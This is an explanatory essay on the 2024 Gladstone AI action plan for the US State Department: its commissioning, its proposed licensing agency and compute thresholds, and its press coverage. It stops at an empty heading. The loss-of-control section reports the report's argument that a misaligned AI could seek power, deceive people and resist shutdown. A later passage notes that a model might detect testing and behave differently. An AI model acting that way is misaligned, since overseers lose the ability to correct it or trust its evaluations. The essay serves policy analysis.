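# The 2024 Gladstone AI report for the State Department: its press launch and its reception in Congress

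## What was the Gladstone report, and who asked for it?

On 11 March 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs US officials on artificial intelligence, published a long plan for preventing catastrophes from the most advanced AI systems. The State Department had paid for it. In *Defense in Depth: An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall (2024) argued that the government urgently needed to intervene. Their proposals included a new federal agency with the power to license AI development. TIME broke the story the same day in *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

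The State Department paid outside authors to write the Gladstone report. The report did not become department policy when it was delivered, and a notice on the first page makes the authors alone responsible for its contents. Jeremie Harris defended the arrangement as ordinary in VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, saying that national security agencies buy such work when a technology is moving fast and they lack the staff to understand it fully.

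### The company and its authors

The Harris brothers came to national security from startups. Jeremie, Gladstone's chief executive when the report came out, did academic research in quantum mechanics before founding SharpestMinds, a marketplace for technical mentorship in AI, according to Penguin Random House's biography of him. SharpestMinds' backers included Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley startup investor, according to Policy Options. Edouard, Gladstone's chief technology officer, is the report's lead author.

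The brothers told VentureBeat that they began to worry about AI in 2019 because of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and became seriously concerned a year later because of GPT-3. They were struck by scaling, the tendency of these models to become more capable as developers make them larger and train them with more computing power. GPT-3 led them to think that the trend was real and that the industry was already well along it. They checked this view with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other laboratories, left their company, and spent the next year doing technical research and briefing defense and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain.

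Beall supplied the Washington experience. He had worked on the Middle East, South Asia and counterterrorism in the Pentagon's policy office, and then as a special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*. He became the first director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Defense Department's main office for AI, and also worked at Amazon Web Services, according to Thunderbird's *Mark Beall*. He was Gladstone's chief executive while the firm was winning the State Department's business. By the time the report appeared, he had left to start a political action committee.

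Federal registration data in HigherGov's *Gladstone Ai Usa* date the firm's founding to 7 October 2021, which is better evidence than VentureBeat's date of 2022. Eight days later the company, with an address in Alexandria, Virginia, registered to seek federal contracts and assistance, so it seems to have planned to sell advice to the government from the start. Jeremie Harris said the market lacked technically informed advice on AI risk from someone independent of both the big technology companies and ideological groups, and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding.

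### How the State Department came to commission it

Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that he and his brother had been briefing US officials, from cabinet secretaries to working-level staff, since 2021. By the brothers' account, the early meetings went well but led to no action. TIME reported that officials agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for dealing with them.

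Late in 2021 the brothers found that the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, or ISN, did see this as its job. The bureau works to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the systems that deliver them, and advanced conventional weapons (U.S. State Department, *Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation*). It runs programs as well as negotiating. Phil Dolliff, then the acting official in charge of its nonproliferation programs, listed offices that deal with threat reduction, export control cooperation, and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction (Dolliff, *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences*).

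AI was an unusual subject for the bureau, but some of its teams had a mandate to work across agencies on risks from emerging technologies. The Harrises were also describing AI in terms familiar to nonproliferation officials, as a capability with military uses that was concentrated in a few places and would get harder to contain as it spread. The bureau may also have influenced the report's content. *Defense in Depth* deals heavily with supply chains, export controls and international monitoring, which are all part of ISN's ordinary work.

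In October 2022 the bureau put out a tender for a report that could inform a decision on whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitors. TIME asked the department what it had decided and got no reply. An archived copy of the State Department's page from March 2023, when Gladstone was working on the report, still described the bureau's mission without mentioning AI.

In the spring of 2024 the bureau offered $2 million in grants for protecting AI research from cyber and physical threats, with applications due by 31 May (U.S. State Department's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*). A second notice, with applications due that November, offered $4 million for work on the proliferation risks of AI models that handle molecules (U.S. State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular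 Models*). In 2026 the department again offered $4 million for the same subject, through the renamed Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. AI had clearly become part of the nonproliferation agenda, but the grants don't show that the Gladstone report was the cause, since the bureau was already interested enough in AI to commission it.

Sources disagree by a month about when the department commissioned the report. Gladstone's description, reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October 2022. TIME, citing public records, gives November 2022 and a contract worth $250,000. The two dates most likely mark different steps, such as the tender (an invitation to bid) and the award (the agency's choice of a bidder), which usually follows some weeks later. The authors say the plan took thirteen months to develop, which suggests a third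 date, January 2023, counting back from delivery in late February 2024. HigherGov lists an award to the company on 11 January 2023 but gives no agency or amount, so it could be the State Department contract, a later change to it, or other business.

$250,000 is a small sum by federal standards. In June 2025 the Air Force gave Gladstone a contract worth up to $5 million for AI in flight testing, and the first order alone was $570,000 (Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence*).

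The department paid for more than one document. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier "Deliverable 2" from 2023, a survey of AI technologies and research directions. For the action plan, they spoke with more than two hundred people: officials in the American, British and Canadian governments, staff at cloud computing companies and AI safety organizations, security experts, and formal and informal contacts inside the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that they also ran workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction looked for flaws in the analysis and recommendations. The firm delivered the 247-page action plan to the department on 26 February 2024. Its executive summary is 13 pages long.

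Most of this history comes from the Harris brothers, who had good reason to present it favorably. The department's own account is brief. An official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report, and said it constantly assesses how AI relates to its goal of protecting US interests (Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*).

### Weaponization and loss of control

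The report sorts the dangers into two categories, both of which depend on the loosely used term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term often means a machine that can do most tasks about as well as a person, which is roughly how TIME explained it to its readers. Harris and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which AGI outperforms humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains, including making long-term plans that would work in the real world. No such system existed in March 2024, but the companies the report calls frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had all said that they intended or expected to build one by the end of the decade or sooner.

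In the first category, weaponization, people use an AI system to do catastrophic harm that would otherwise take rare skill or a large organization. The examples include biological, chemical and cyber attacks, mass disinformation and swarms of armed robots. In one scenario that Egan quotes, someone types a single command to crash the North American electric grid, and the system's response is good enough for the attack to succeed. The authors presented this as a danger of future systems. VentureBeat wrote at the time that no existing AI could fully carry out such attacks, but that there were early signs of progress toward them.

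The second category, loss of control, requires no intent to harm. Developers train a system whose goals turn out to differ from the ones they meant to give it (researchers call this a failure of alignment), and the system is so capable that people cannot contain its impact. The Gladstone report argues that even slightly wrong goals would be dangerous because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more power and without interruptions. A system that is very good at finding effective strategies will therefore tend to find ones that involve gaining influence, deceiving people, or preventing anyone from switching it off before it finishes its task.

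In support of that argument, Harris and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Alexander Turner and others, *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, which proves a version of it for idealized agents that always choose the best available action. The proof doesn't establish whether the AI systems companies train resemble those agents, and much of the dispute over loss of control depends on that.

In *On the Gladstone Report*, Mowshowitz (2024), a sympathetic reader, accepted the danger but found the category of loss of control too narrow, because the report traces it only to failed alignment. He argued that people might also give up control on purpose, since in a competitive economy those who delegate more to AI get ahead of those who delegate less. The report does not cover that possibility, and it sets aside several other kinds of AI risk that it describes as important.

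The two categories share causes. Competition pushes the labs to spend on capability before safety. Weak security would let a foreign government or a criminal group steal a model and turn it into a weapon. The more widely powerful models spread, the more people might misuse one or lose control of it.

The authors' proposals depend on two more terms, compute and compute threshold. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It appeals to regulators because it can be measured before anyone knows what the finished model can do, and because the largest training runs need many specialized chips. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a legal rule applies. But as methods improve, a given level of ability takes less compute every year, and the authors concede that this could eventually make control through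 chips impractical.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and in effect they are the model. A company that publishes them (open weights) lets anyone run, study or alter the model. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world." The authors worried that a user who holds the weights can cheaply strip out the safety features, and that the company cannot take the weights back after publishing them.

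### Federal AI policy in March 2024

When the report came out, Washington had been talking about AI for a year, but Congress had passed very little legislation on it. Four senators, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, had held nine closed sessions, called the AI Insight Forums, with executives, researchers and advocates between September and December 2023. The policy roadmap they planned to base on the forums was still two months away.

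The rules that did exist came from the White House. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department and share the results of its safety tests. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that US policy used thresholds to trigger extra transparency and regulatory requirements, but had set no limit above which training became illegal. The next president could cancel the order with a signature, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

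Congress had passed laws on AI research and on the government's own use of AI, but no general law for the companies that build it. The kind of licensing agency Gladstone wanted would have needed such a law. Egan reported that when CNN asked the White House about the report, spokesperson Robyn Patterson praised the executive order and said the president would keep urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states with laws on frontier AI safety, while Congress was still considering its own measures.

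## What did the report want the government to do?

Harris and colleagues divided their plan into five "lines of effort", a military planning term for groups of tasks that serve a common aim. The president would start with temporary safeguards. Congress would later replace them with a permanent law and a new agency, and diplomats would try to spread the same rules abroad. The title *Defense in Depth* refers to the plan's use of several overlapping controls so that no single failure leads to disaster. The authors admitted that some of the measures had no precedent and that some might prove flawed. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that he was asking how to add safeguards so that people could enjoy AI's benefits, not how to stop its development.

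### What the executive branch could do first

The executive branch would carry out the first line of effort alone, over one to three years, because the authors feared that AI would advance faster than the normal policymaking process could respond. They wanted an AI Observatory to keep the government informed about the most advanced systems, and interim rules on how companies develop and use them. An interagency task force would oversee the rules. The government would also tighten its control over the supply chain for advanced AI, which VentureBeat described as including cloud services and models as well as hardware.

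It was unclear whether the president had the power to impose such rules. Mowshowitz wrote in *On the Gladstone Report* that the authors named four laws that might provide it, but warned that these might not apply. One was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Biden had already used it to make AI companies report their largest training runs. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, also counted that law among the most promising sources of authority, along with export controls and emergency economic powers, but concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

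If the executive branch could not compel the companies, the authors proposed asking them to comply voluntarily, including by pausing at 10²⁶ operations. Mowshowitz doubted that the major labs would agree to that without much stronger evidence of danger.

The second line of effort was to prepare for emergencies. Agencies would set up working groups, train officials, agree on which signs count as warnings of an AI incident, and write contingency plans for specific scenarios. The executive branch can do all of this under its existing powers, although Congress would have to fund any large expansion. TIME noted that the plan called for heavy investment in teaching officials about the technology. Gladstone ran briefings for this purpose, so the company stood to gain from its own advice.

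The third line of effort was research and standards. The government would fund work on AI safety, including alignment methods that might still work on AGI. According to Mowshowitz, the report recommended that researchers share work on public models openly, that the government help outside researchers get access to the labs' private models, and that national security researchers do the most sensitive work in secret. Agencies can write standards and redirect some existing money, but a large new research program would again depend on Congress.

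The report acknowledged that the available safety tests could prove little. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Developers can also tailor a model to pass a test, and a sufficiently capable model might recognize that it was being tested and behave differently. These limits matter for the rest of the plan because a licensing agency would need some way to decide which models were safe.

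### A new agency with the power to license AI

The fourth line of effort was for Congress and was meant to provide for safety over the longer term, defined as four years or more. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration, or FAISA, to write rules for advanced AI and license its development and deployment. TIME reported that companies would need the agency's permission to train and deploy new models above one compute threshold, and that training above a higher one would be illegal. The agency could raise the higher threshold as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models proved to have dangerous abilities.

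The argument for a legal limit is that a lab that slows down on its own loses ground to its rivals, even if all of them would prefer to go more slowly. A limit that applies to every lab removes that disadvantage. The report also said that a ban might reduce the pressure on chipmakers to produce faster hardware.

The report also wanted Congress to make developers civilly liable for harm. By Mowshowitz's account, this liability would rest on a duty of care that required developers to prevent accidental harm, stop their systems from breaking into other people's, and protect their models' weights against theft and unauthorized use. A developer could volunteer for stricter regulation in exchange for protection from strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault. Mowshowitz pointed out that the duty to prevent unauthorized use would in effect forbid open weights,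 since a company that publishes its weights cannot control who uses them.

Gladstone AI wanted criminal penalties for the worst violations. Mowshowitz agreed that defying an order to stop should be a felony, but thought that an offense of breaching "the conditions" might be too vague. Under the report's proposals, responsibility for an accident or an attack could extend to every level of the AI supply chain, including suppliers as well as developers.

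The proposed legal framework also included emergency powers. In a fast-moving crisis, officials could suspend a license, order a company to switch off particular abilities or take precautions, or even impose a general moratorium. Companies could sue for economic losses if an order later proved unjustified. Mowshowitz disliked the term "emergency powers" but wanted the government to have some way to make a company stop while officials worked out what was happening.

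To the objection that regulation would hurt American companies, the authors replied that their rules would not affect most AI work. They accepted that the most advanced developers would bear some cost, but argued that better security would also help the United States by making its models harder for rivals to steal. Mowshowitz found this reasonable but thought the authors had missed the strongest objection, that governments often regulate badly. He argued that lobbyists and legislators rewrite careful proposals before they become law, and that large companies may later learn to use the law against smaller competitors. He still preferred regulation to doing nothing.

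### Open weights and efficiency research

TIME reported that the authors wanted officials to "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violators. Edouard Harris called this "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" and said the authors had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives. He told VentureBeat that open models have real benefits for safety research, but the risks outweigh those benefits as models become more powerful. No one knew how to measure how dangerous an open model could become after others trained it further. He wanted early controls while researchers worked on that problem, so that companies could later publish larger models safely.

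Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) was sympathetic and agreed that open models make the risks harder for policymakers to manage. But he pointed out that an American ban would not bind developers abroad, and wondered whether open-source work would move to Europe. Gladstone AI answered that nobody can withdraw a model's weights after publication. This is a reason to worry about open weights anywhere, but it doesn't solve the problem of models published outside the United States. For that, the plan depended on other governments adopting similar rules.

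The Biden administration did not adopt the idea. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government gather evidence about open models and be ready to act if the risks grew, but not restrict them yet.

The authors also suggested that the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes AI more efficient, to keep compute limits from losing their effect. Mowshowitz wrote that their examples of work from outside the major labs included FlashAttention, a faster way to perform one of the main calculations in a language model, and AutoGPT, a program that lets a model carry out a series of tasks by itself.

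Such a rule would apply to far more than the few companies that build frontier models, because academics and hobbyists publish this kind of work all the time. The Gladstone report conceded that the rule might harm the American AI industry and might not be feasible. Mowshowitz understood the reason for it but thought it went too far.

### Chips and international law

The fifth line of effort would extend the American rules to other countries. The report proposed a treaty on AI safeguards, an International AI Agency to check that countries complied, and an agreement among allies to control the supply chain. The executive branch can negotiate all of this, but the Senate would have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds vote. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why China would join, or of how the system would work if it stayed out.

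Chips were central to the plan because a government can count and track them, which it cannot easily do with software. According to TIME, the report said that controlling the spread of AI hardware might be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety. It suggested that the government explore making export licenses conditional on built-in technology that could reveal whether a buyer was using the chips for a large training run. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that such technology could also help countries verify compliance with a treaty.

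The authors acknowledged a risk in this idea: if American rules become too burdensome, foreign buyers will have more reason to develop their own chips, and the United States will lose its influence over the supply. Mowshowitz wrote that they stopped short of proposing more intrusive monitoring for this reason. The idea would also be harder to put into practice than the location checks in the Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes, because a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing.

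### The 18-month breakout timeline

The report based the strictness of its proposed rules on an "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train an AI system from scratch that equaled the best existing one. The term comes from nuclear policy, where breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A longer timeline gives a government more time to notice the attempt and respond. As an example, the report described rules under which training an equivalent of GPT-4 would take 18 months, even on worst-case assumptions.

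A rough calculation, not from the Gladstone report, shows what this means in hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. To perform that many in eighteen months, or about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, a group would need to run about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Nvidia's A100, a chip that many AI companies used at the time, can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ per second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that rate, which is realistic for a large training run, the group would need about 3,600 chips. With Nvidia's newer H100, it would need about 1,100.

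These are small numbers for the industry. Meta alone planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. To preserve an 18-month margin on these assumptions, a government would have to stop every group it did not trust from getting even a few thousand A100s, or notice quickly when one did.

Better methods would make the task even harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a group that started a year later would need about 1,200 A100s for the same 18-month project. At the fast end, it would need about 60, which a government would have little hope of finding. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more ordinary work. A legal limit would also give developers a strong reason to look for methods that use less compute.

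The report uses the 18-month target to derive an example set of licensing thresholds with four tiers. Each tier happens to contain one of OpenAI's main language models.

| Tier | Training compute, in operations | Treatment in the example | OpenAI model in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ | Largely free of restrictions | GPT-2 |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Some duties, including a check of the model's test score | GPT-3 |
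| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Strict controls, including protection of the weights | GPT-3.5 |
| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | Too dangerous to develop for now | GPT-4 |

A model could also enter Tier 3 by scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. This was a way to catch models more capable than their training compute suggested. OpenAI had reported a score of 70% for GPT-3.5. But only developers in Tier 2 had to check the score, so an unusually efficient model in Tier 1 could escape notice.

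Tier 3 would have affected companies that published their models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists an estimate of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Llama-3-70B, whose weights Meta published in April 2024, a month after the Gladstone report came out. Under the example rules, Meta would have had to keep those weights secret. Anthropic's Claude 2, at an estimated 3.9 × 10²⁴, would have been in the same tier.

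The tiers counted only training compute, a weakness that became clearer after 2024. A model can also give better answers if it does more computation each time someone uses it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it did 10,000 times more computation per use. Such a model would be at the bottom of Tier 3 but would match models far above the limit for a ban.

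### Were the numbers proposals?

The thresholds soon became the most disputed part of the plan. Ben Brooks, who had worked on public policy for Stability AI, a company that publishes open models, read them as proposals and found them too low. So did Mowshowitz, although he called such tiers the only sane way to regulate. He saw no great danger in publishing the weights of GPT-3.5, and thought Tier 3 should start no lower than 10²⁵ and more realistically at 10²⁶. He considered 10²⁷ the lowest sane and realistic threshold for an outright ban. He also objected that a ban at 10²⁵ would cover models already on the market, so the government would have to either force companies to withdraw them or leave those companies with a permanent monopoly.

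Edouard Harris replied in a comment on the post that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations." They showed how a regulator could calculate mutually consistent thresholds. He wrote that the field was changing so fast that any specific figure might soon be out of date, and that the full document described the figures as only illustrations in several places. The executive summary supports him, since it says the authors expected regulators to set their own thresholds and keep them up to date.

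Mowshowitz accepted the correction but replied that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway. He thought the report should have repeated the warning wherever a reader might see a figure by itself, and that people should only offer examples they would actually choose. Both points are fair. Harris and colleagues did not recommend a ban at 10²⁵, but they recommended a system that includes a ban and illustrated it with a very strict one.

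TIME and Mowshowitz also differed on where the example ban would begin. TIME put it just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, while Mowshowitz put it at 10²⁵, which is below the usual estimates for both models. The executive summary gives no figure. OpenAI has never said how much compute it used for GPT-4, so TIME may have believed the total was slightly under 10²⁵. TIME may also have been thinking of the voluntary pause at 10²⁶, which is above both models. Harris praised TIME for calling the threshold an example, but did not say whether GPT-4 was above or below it. Mowshowitz was working from the tiers themselves, so his figure is probably the right one for the example, and it puts GPT-4 in the banned tier.

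A ban at 10²⁵ was strict even compared with other proposed bans. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares later proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would prohibit training above a specific amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷.

Governments have mostly used compute thresholds for milder purposes than banning training. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute can identify models that deserve a closer look. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in roughly this way, to decide which general-purpose models carry extra duties. Setting such a threshold too low creates unnecessary paperwork for some developers, but in the Gladstone example it would stop them from training the model at all.

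### The chances of a training ban

Responding to TIME's summary of the recommendation, Allen told the magazine that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training runs above a certain size. He did not expect Washington to start setting such limits "absent some kind of exogenous shock." Mowshowitz was more hopeful about the long run. He guessed that Allen would have said the same about a reporting threshold a year or two earlier, before Biden introduced one, and he expected more shocks.

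In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had made a breakthrough in cybersecurity abilities. President Trump responded in June with an executive order that set up a channel for companies to consult the government before releasing their most advanced models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the administration's steps amounted to licensing in practice. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), stressed that the order's framework was voluntary and did not require a license. The order applied to the release of models and left companies free to train them at any size.

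## How was the report launched, and what did the press tell readers?

The public first heard of the report two weeks after Gladstone delivered it. At 9 a.m. Washington time on Monday, 11 March, TIME published an article marked "Exclusive" by its correspondent Billy Perrigo, who had obtained the report in advance and interviewed both Harris brothers. Perrigo's second article that day, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, covered worries that lab staff had shared privately with the authors.

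Gladstone published the report on its website the same morning. In the launch text, which beSpacific reproduced, Gladstone first mentioned that the State Department had commissioned the work and called it the "first-ever assessment" of the security risks from weaponized and misaligned AI. Edouard Harris explained the report in a Twitter thread, and Jeremie Harris presented it in a video on the company's site. Beall also launched his political action committee that day.

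The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also posted about the report on Monday. Its post quoted three phrases from the report, all of which appear in the first two paragraphs of Perrigo's main article.

### What each side gets from an exclusive

In an exclusive, one outlet sees a document before its competitors do. The author can choose the first reader and expect longer and more prominent coverage than a press release would bring. The outlet can publish first, and its reporter has time to study the document. Other outlets then have to catch up quickly, and the easiest way is to repeat the first account.

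TIME did not explain how it obtained the report, but Gladstone very probably agreed to the arrangement, because the brothers gave interviews for both articles and TIME and Gladstone published on the same morning. Harris and colleagues also knew Perrigo's work, since their executive summary cites two articles he wrote for TIME in 2023, including one about AI executives who compared the technology's risks to pandemics and nuclear war.

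Other outlets covered the report soon after TIME. The image files in the Daily Mail's *AI poses 'extinction-level' threat* (2024) are time-stamped about two to four hours after TIME published its story. That is very little time to obtain and read a report of about 250 pages, and the article quotes nothing from the report beyond what was already in the executive summary or in TIME.

CNN took longer and did more reporting of its own. Matt Egan interviewed Jeremie Harris on Tuesday, 12 March. The Australian broadcaster 9News carried what seems to be an early version of Egan's article, which describes the report as one that "its authors said" the State Department had commissioned. Egan had also found a 2022 notice in which the department's Office of the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund offered up to $250,000 for an assessment of the "proliferation and security risks" of advanced AI. By the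 final version, which the Colorado television station KRDO republished, an official had confirmed the commission, so Egan no longer needed this evidence.

More coverage followed on Wednesday, including articles in the conservative blog Hot Air and the insurance trade publication Claims Journal. Ian Krietzberg of the financial news site TheStreet seems to have been the first journalist outside TIME to say that he had reviewed the whole report. He published his assessment, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024), on 20 March, nine days after the launch.

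### What the public could read

Anyone could download the 13-page executive summary, but readers had to ask Gladstone for the full report. In *On the Gladstone Report*, published on 20 March, Mowshowitz wrote that he had requested a copy as a member of the media and did not yet know whether he would get one. Later in the same post, he went through the full document section by section. Others got it sooner, including a user of the forum LessWrong who had already skimmed it when posting *AI Safety Action Plan* on launch day.

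The version Gladstone released may differ from the one it delivered to the department. TIME counted 247 pages in the delivered document, while Mowshowitz counted 284 in the released one, or 161 without the acknowledgments, references and appendices. Gladstone may have added material in the two weeks between delivery and publication, or the two counts may have included different things.

The request form mattered because the summary left out the most controversial proposals. It described a new agency with licensing powers, criminal and civil liability, emergency powers and export controls. It did not mention a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, or restrictions on publishing research that makes AI more efficient. TIME reported all three, starting with the limit on computing power.

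In the first few days, TIME was most people's only source for the strictest parts of the plan. Other outlets had to rely on TIME's description or leave those parts out. A congressional aide who read only the summary would have learned about the licensing agency but not the training ban.

### Eight stories compared

The stories below come from general news outlets, the trade press, and publications on the left and right. Common Dreams is a progressive news site, Fox Business belongs to the same company as Fox News, and VentureBeat covers the technology industry. The table gives the main claim of each headline, or of the opening sentence for Common Dreams (2024). It also includes Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*, VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* and Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned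 Report* (2024). The disclaimer is the notice that the report's views are not those of the State Department or the US government.

| Outlet | Main claim | Source of the warning | Disclaimer | First recommendation | Skeptic quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | US must act to avert "extinction-level" threat | Government-commissioned report | Yes | Legal limit on training compute | Greg Allen |
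| CNN | AI could pose "extinction-level" threat | State Department-commissioned report | Yes | New AI agency | None |
| Daily Mail | AI poses "extinction-level" threat | "State Department report" | Yes | Temporary ban above a compute limit | None |
| Fox Business | "Uncontrollable" systems could turn on humans | "US-funded report" | No | Interim safeguards | None |
| Common Dreams | AI could pose "extinction-level threat" | State Department-commissioned report | No | New federal agency | Greg Allen, from TIME |
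| VentureBeat | Plan offers ways to avoid catastrophic risks | State Department-commissioned report | No | AI Observatory | None |
| Claims Journal | AI is creating new kinds of weapons of mass destruction | Government-commissioned report | No | Interim safeguards, including export controls | None |
| TheStreet | "A lot of hype, but a good plan" | Government-commissioned report | No | Interim safeguards | Several |

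None of the eight stories quotes a member of Congress or mentions asking one for comment, although the plan's central proposals needed new laws. The Daily Mail did mention that Jeremie Harris had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in December 2023. The stories also include no response from a lab. TIME asked OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their employees' concerns but got no immediate reply.

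Of the seven outlets that followed TIME, only CNN, VentureBeat and TheStreet show signs of having read beyond the summary and TIME's articles. Egan's article for CNN included an example of an AI-powered attack on the electric grid, which was in neither the summary nor TIME. It also included informal risk estimates from lab staff, but those could have come from Edouard Harris's Twitter thread. VentureBeat quoted the report's technical argument about why a misaligned system might seek power, and went through all five lines of effort with both Harris brothers. Krietzberg's article for TheStreet quoted several of the report's admissions about the limits of its evidence.

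The other four outlets based their accounts of the report's contents on the summary, TIME, or both. Claims Journal used only the summary, so its article did not mention a training ban. Fox Business cited TIME as its source for the strictest proposals but garbled the limit on how much computing power a company could use to train a model. It described a "leash" on the level of computing power "AI is set at," which does not meaningfully describe any rule in the plan.

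The disclaimer was on the first page of the summary. Fox Business, Common Dreams, VentureBeat and Claims Journal all quoted the summary but left out the disclaimer, though all four made clear that the government had commissioned the report rather than written it.

The outlets' politics made surprisingly little difference to how they covered the report. Fox Business and Common Dreams both quoted the summary's sentence about the "clear and urgent need" for intervention and treated the warning as credible. Common Dreams added a paragraph about AI and climate disinformation. Hot Air criticized Vice President Kamala Harris in *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* (2024), but also thought that someone ought to be attending to the dangers.

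### How skeptics appeared in the coverage

Readers heard few doubts about the report in its first week. Greg Allen, the only skeptic in TIME's main article, mainly doubted that the government would adopt the training ban, rather than that the danger was real or that the ban would work.

Common Dreams reused Allen's remark but overstated its scope. The article described the proposals for a new federal agency and limits on AI's growth, then said that "experts" thought "such a move" unlikely. Allen was one expert, and the remark it quoted was about the training ban, not the agency.

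The background material in the early stories mostly supported the warning. TIME cited polls from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, in which 77% of voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Egan mentioned the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction within three decades, and a survey in which 42% of chief executives said AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. Both reporters also included some of the report's own reservations. Egan, for example, noted its warning that regulation could be harmful if AI developed more slowly than expected.

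Krietzberg gave skeptics much more space, but two of the three he quoted were talking about claims of AI doom in general. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, had made his comments the year before, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had made hers to the New Yorker. Only David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, discussed the report itself. He doubted that AGI was close but liked much of the plan. None of the eight stories quoted an outside expert who had clearly read the report and rejected it.

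### Where "extinction-level threat" came from

TIME's opening sentence quoted the phrases "quickly and decisively" and "extinction-level threat," the second of which dominated the headlines. Neither phrase is in the executive summary. Both came from the full report, which TIME's reporter, Billy Perrigo, had but most other reporters did not.

The best available clue to where the phrase appears in the full report is *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. *The Problem* quotes the phrase as part of Gladstone's warning about losing control of general AI systems, so it applies to only one of the report's two categories of danger.

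TIME applied the phrase "extinction-level threat" broadly, to the national security risks of AI as a whole, while CNN's Matt Egan applied it to "the most advanced AI systems." Both said that this was the worst case. Fox Business wrote of "human extinction" instead, and said that weaponization as well as loss of control could cause it.

The summary by Harris and colleagues includes extinction among its risks only in a footnote, which defines catastrophic risks as risks of events "up to and including" those that would lead to human extinction. The main text is about weapons of mass destruction, stolen models, an arms race and threats to global security. Those terms suited a report for a nonproliferation bureau and made the plan sound closer to ordinary national security policy.

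TIME quoted the phrase accurately, and the authors had plainly meant to cover extinction. But TIME chose one of the most alarming lines in a very long document, and that choice affected later coverage. Claims Journal worked from the summary and led with weapons of mass destruction. VentureBeat, which had its own interviews and read further into the report, wrote about "catastrophic" risks. Neither article used the word "extinction". CNN, the Daily Mail and Common Dreams all put TIME's phrase in the headline or the first sentence. Eight days after the launch, CDO Magazine (2024), a trade publication for data executives, still opened with it.

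This comparison covers only a handful of stories. CNN might have picked the phrase even if TIME had not, since it is vivid and Egan had evidently seen more than the summary. But outlets that had only the summary and TIME's articles must have taken the phrase from TIME or from someone repeating it.

### From "commissioned" to "confirmed"

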